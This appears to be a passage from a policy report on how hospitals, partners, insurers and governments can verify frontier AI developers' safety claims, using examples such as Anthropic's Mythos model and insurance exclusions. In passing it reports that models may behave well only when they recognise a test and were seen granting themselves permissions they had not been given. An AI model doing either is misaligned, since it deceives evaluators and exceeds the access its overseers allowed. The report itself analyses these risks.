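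| An authority can withdraw recognition, and does | Drug withdrawals | TRUSTe; the 737 MAX after the first crash | Possible for hosted models, but nobody can recall published weights |

Measurement is the biggest difficulty for frontier AI. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need three million representative chart summaries without a dangerous mistake to show that a model's rate of such mistakes is below one in a million. This method doesn't work for misuse, because attackers search for a prompt that gets past the safeguards instead of picking requests at random, so three million harmless answers are weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

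Aviation engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters from how often individual parts fail, and they add independent backups until the calculated chance of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX was to let MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, depend on one sensor. Nobody can calculate a frontier model's risk this way, because the model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Unlike a sensor, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason.

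Payment would be easier to fix in principle, for instance with the common fund that Anthropic's framework suggests. But in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited company hired the auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Congress did create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors, which is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

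Frontier AI models are easier to re-check than factory emissions. The engineers in Gujarat had to return quickly because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat the tests months later or try better ones. With only about five frontier developers, re-checking a random 20% of annual assessments would mean one a year, so an authority should probably re-check every assessment.

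Incident reports are also most useful when they cover near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have far fewer incidents to learn from than airlines, so each one is more valuable. But California's reporting rules may not cover near misses such as OpenAI's in September.

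For a hospital, the most useful idea from drug regulation is approval for a stated use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a health regulator could similarly approve one version of a model for medication review after a trial comparing pharmacists who used it with pharmacists who did not. The hospital could rely on the result for that task without assuming anything about the model's other uses. A trial like this could not show that the model is unable to help someone make a pathogen. To judge that risk, an authority would have to rely on experts' attempts to misuse the model, so its approval would account only for the kinds of misuse those experts thought to try.

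## What customers, business partners and governments can check for themselves

A hospital can test how well a model reviews medication without waiting for a regulator to run a trial. Its pharmacists could give the model 600 old prescriptions, each with a dangerous problem that somebody caught at the time, and count how many of those problems it misses. If it misses none, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one such problem in 200. They should also count false alarms, because a model that flagged every prescription would miss no problems.

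The first premise of the argument for licensing, that relying parties cannot check most claims for themselves, is therefore much weaker for some claims than for others. But the pharmacists' trial would not show whether the developer trains on patient records. For that, the hospital needs an enforceable promise or help from someone with more access.

### What the standard contracts promise

OpenAI promises in its standard services agreement of May 2025 not to use customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on customers' content. Customers can sue or go to arbitration if a developer breaks its contract, so these promises are worth more than the same words on a website. The developers promise much less about how well their models work.

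| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | Will broadly match its documentation, with no promise of accuracy |
| Most that a customer can normally recover | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees, or more for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Lawsuits against the customer that the developer will cover | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions |
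| Outside audits | None mentioned in the main terms | A copy of the latest security audit report, once a year on request |
| When the customer can leave early | At any time | Mainly if OpenAI breaches the contract or materially cuts functions or security |

Both contracts also incorporate a separate data processing addendum. Where European data protection law applies, the addendum must let the customer audit how the supplier handles personal data, but that right does not cover checking whether a model is safe.

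Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million when the model's mistake forces it to cancel operations. It could normally recover $200,000 at most, and perhaps nothing, because both contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A false claim therefore costs the developers little. The exclusion is no sign that they have special doubts about their products, though, because ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

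A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for a warranty of the safety claim it relies on, with a much higher cap. In an earlier example, 70 of 100 developers made a true claim, 20 were mistaken and 10 were lying. If a costly warranty deterred all the liars but none of the sincere developers, a claim with a warranty would have a 0.78 chance of being true. An AAL-2 audit (the second of the four assurance levels) alone raised the chance to 0.89 by catching most of the mistakes. With both, the chance would be 0.97, because the warranty deters the lies that the audit tends to miss.

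Customers also need to know when a developer weakens its safety policy. Neither contract requires the developer to tell customers about changes to its frontier AI framework. OpenAI lets customers leave if it materially weakens its security measures, but they must give notice within five business days of the update, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. A hospital could miss that deadline because it didn't know about the update. It should ask for advance notice, a month or two to decide, and a refund if it leaves.

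A small rural hospital probably can't negotiate any of this alone. It could join other hospitals in a purchasing group, as many American hospitals already do for drugs and equipment. It also doesn't need the developer's permission to limit how it uses a model, for instance by having a pharmacist approve every change to a prescription. No authority licenses developers, so a hospital that waited for a licence would give up the model's benefits indefinitely.

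### What Anthropic's partners could confirm

Business partners sometimes get access that ordinary customers do not. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* also offered access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

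These partners were relying on a claim of danger, which reverses the usual stakes. If Mythos had turned out to be ordinary, they would have wasted some engineers' time, but ignoring a true warning might have let criminals break into their systems. When the gain from acting on a true claim is nine times the loss from acting on a false one, it makes sense to act if the claim has more than a 0.1 probability of being true, so the partners were right to start before anyone had confirmed it. With such a low threshold, their participation shows only that they didn't think the claim was absurd, so Ball went too far in taking it as a sign that they believed the danger was real.

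By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious, so Mythos was better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they were.

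One partner, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser and rated 180 of them highly severe. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* cautions that a single severe flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. Mythos repeatedly tried one route that human researchers had used before, but a design change that Mozilla had since made blocked every attempt. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws, though no human team could have matched Mythos's speed.

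Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was less impressed with Mythos. He signed a contract for access but never got it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's team decided that only one was real, and that it was minor. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing".

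Stenberg acknowledges that curl is an unusually hard target, and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes to it in less than a year. His result is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's claim about software in general, but stronger evidence that Mythos adds little where developers have already used other AI tools thoroughly.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could carry out attacks in addition to finding flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed them all. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore declines to say, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, whether Mythos could break into a well-defended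 system.

The partners and the institute could confirm much of what Anthropic said about Mythos because anyone with the code can check a flaw once the model has found it. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, which they could not confirm in the same way. Direct access is better for showing what a model can do than what it will never do. Anthropic also chose who got access. The roughly 150 organisations it added in June, including power and water suppliers, each had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Those requirements are sensible for a dangerous model, but a partner that needs to keep testing later versions should have the right to do so written into its contract.

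### Investors and insurers

Investors get information that customers might never think to ask for, because securities law punishes misleading omissions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure in its share-offering documents that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Investors who doubt a safety claim can also pay less for the shares, so they don't have to choose between trusting the claim completely and not investing.

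An insurer can likewise charge more when it has doubts. Unlike most auditors, it also loses money directly if it misjudges the risk, so its willingness to cover a developer could be valuable evidence. But many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law.

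An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend that its clients look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. More than 90% of the AI risks that insurers now cover are in policies that do not mention AI. A hospital should therefore reread its policy at each renewal.

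A few insurers explicitly cover AI, often after running simulations to see how frequently a system fails. The insurer then loses money if it has underestimated the risk. The voice company ElevenLabs got a policy for its AI agents after they passed more than 5,000 simulated attacks for a certificate called AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company writes the AIUC-1 standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It has a reason to certify generously, as credit rating agencies did before 2008, but it also has to pay when a certified agent causes an insured loss.

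The price of an insurance policy can be more informative than a certificate. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for $50 million of cover, it presumably expects to pay out less than $1 million in an average year, which would mean it thinks the chance of a loss that uses up the whole policy is below 2% in any year. A customer could ask what the premium is as well as asking for the certificate. It should also check which model the policy covers, because some policies apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model and may not cover its replacement.

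Customers could demand proof of insurance instead of a licence. Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't show they have the relevant cover. This could work for losses of a few million dollars. But Munich Re, one of the few companies that insure against AI errors, offers at most $50 million. The largest developers want billions in cover, which the head of the AI insurer Testudo says does not exist "on planet Earth". A customer that insisted on insurance against a catastrophe would have to reject every frontier developer, as would one that insisted on a licence today.

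### Governments as testers and buyers

Governments can employ specialists and use classified information, so the first premise should apply to them least. Britain's institute has shown what a government body can do, but its findings can go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos failed the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which tests an attack on industrial control systems. The institute warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the machinery. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

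The American testing centre, CAISI, is in a weaker position. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump wants officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year (Third Way's figure was $15 million), about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but it also gives politicians a chance to soften a finding before outsiders see it.

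The same government can test a developer's models, license them and buy them. In Anthropic's case, CAISI tested the models, the Commerce Department approved them, and the Pentagon wanted to use them on terms that the company refused. A government has reason to overlook a model's faults if it badly wants to use the model, and to look for faults if it is angry with the developer. Publishing test results before any department decides what to buy would make both kinds of pressure easier to notice.

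A government can demand evidence as a buyer, without passing a licensing law. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, though agencies can grant waivers. A companion memorandum told agencies to bar suppliers from training public AI products on non-public government data without consent. These rules set conditions for a particular use, which suits an agency better than a general judgment of the developer.

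Other purchasing rules have less to do with testing. A bill from Representatives Gottheimer and LaLota would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on open models developed in China, according to MeriTalk. There may be good security reasons for this, but an American model could meet the condition without being safe.

Governments also know how to write promises that a company can't easily escape. A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In September's White House accord, the companies only "believe" that each "should" adopt the four layers of controls. The official writes that any government lawyer would strike out both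 words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. A purchasing department could insist on "will" and on a right to inspect.

### An office that drafts letters

Suppose an office wants a model to draft routine letters, such as appointment confirmations and replies to complaints, and an employee will read each one before sending it. In this invented example, the model would save $20,000 of staff time a year if the developer's claims about its accuracy are true, and the office would lose $10,000 in corrections and apologies if they are false. The office would gain on average if the probability that the claims are true is above a threshold of 0.33, so it can rely even on an unchecked claim, which has a probability of 0.7.

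A short trial would still be worthwhile. If staff try the model on 300 old requests and find no serious mistake in its drafts, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts will contain one. The office should also get a written promise that the developer won't train on its correspondence. It should not require a licence or an audit. The staff time needed to read an audit report properly could cost more than the mistakes the audit would prevent.

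Advertising copy needs more care than routine letters. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical five-person marketing firm whose AI-drafted advertisement infringes a competitor's trademarked slogan. One of the new exclusions could leave the firm uninsured for the lawsuit. Anthropic's promise to defend customers would not help either, because it excludes trademark claims over the commercial use of a model's output. Searching for the slogan before publishing would protect the firm better than asking whether Anthropic had a licence.

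### A grid operator that hands over control

Suppose an electricity grid operator wants AI agents to open and close switches on its network without asking a person first. The agents would save it $20 million if the developer's claims about their reliability are true. If the claims are false, a blackout would cost the operator $180 million in repairs and penalties and cost everyone else $1.8 billion.

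If the operator counts only its own losses, its threshold is 0.9, and a strict authority's licence would be enough because it raises the chance that a claim is true from 0.7 to 0.95. If the operator counts everybody's losses, the threshold is 0.99 and the licence falls short. To get from 0.7 to 0.99, the operator needs evidence that is about 42 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio is nine for the strict licence, so the operator would also need independent evidence with a ratio of almost five.

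Reducing the possible damage may be easier than finding that much evidence. The operator could let the agents control only equipment whose failure would affect a small area, and keep automatic protection that the agents can't switch off. If this cut the total loss to $60 million and the savings to $15 million, the threshold would fall to 0.8. An AAL-2 audit, at 0.89, would then be enough if it covered the reliability claim.

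An independent audit should be a condition of this use, and the auditor should examine the installed system, including the exact model version and everything the agents can reach. The operator should also test the agents in a simulation of its own network, with people attacking and defending it. Britain's institute did not include defenders in its tests. An operator that relied on Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower in April would have had outdated evidence within weeks.

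In October, American agencies published ten voluntary practices, which are the federal guidance closest to this case. They are for organisations that train and test advanced AI, but a grid operator could borrow several. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, planting decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and having a plan to shut agents down if monitoring fails. The operator should measure for itself how long a shutdown takes.

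The operator also has to be able to run the grid without the agents. Under its standard terms, Anthropic can suspend a service for legal or security reasons, or if a supplier cuts it off, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Customers of Fable 5 lost access in a single evening in June, and an operator that had already dismissed its experienced control-room staff would have been in serious trouble.

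A developer's licence from a strict authority would be useful extra evidence, but it could not replace these checks, because the authority would not have seen this operator's switches. A grid regulator's approval of the installation would be more relevant. In North America, the people who direct the high-voltage grid in real time must already hold a certificate from NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards, and it would be odd to require less of software that takes over part of their work.

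### Those who have no say

If the operator gives the agents full control based on a 0.95 chance, then on average it gains $10 million and everyone else loses $90 million. Even if the operator's managers are careful and honest and have read every page of the developer's documents, their decision would still be bad for the people who depend on the grid.

Households, shops and patients on ventilators bear most of the risk in this example, but they don't choose the model. They can't test it or negotiate a warranty, and few of them could move to another grid. A terrorist who uses a model to help design a pathogen is also a customer, but won't insist on a certificate, and the people infected may never have heard of the developer.

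Private arrangements can protect bystanders to some extent. The think tank LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has little reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street has reason to reward the homeowner with a lower premium. But this works only if insurers cover the risk, and many are preparing to exclude AI. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

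Lawsuits could make the operator take other people's losses into account, if the victims could prove their case and the operator could pay. A $1.8 billion blackout might well bankrupt the operator, and its contract would let it recover only a year's fees from the developer. Lawsuits also can't compensate people who die in a pandemic.

The strongest reason for public rules is that a customer's choice can harm other people. A customer that bears nearly all the risk itself, like the office with its letters, can reasonably set its own threshold. When most of the loss would fall on others, a public authority should set the threshold. It should also count the benefits to those people, since reliable agents might make electricity cheaper for the same households. Regulators make mistakes too, and some give in to the companies they supervise. But people who lose electricity can complain to a grid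 regulator and vote against the politicians responsible for it, while they have no say in a contract between the operator and an AI developer.
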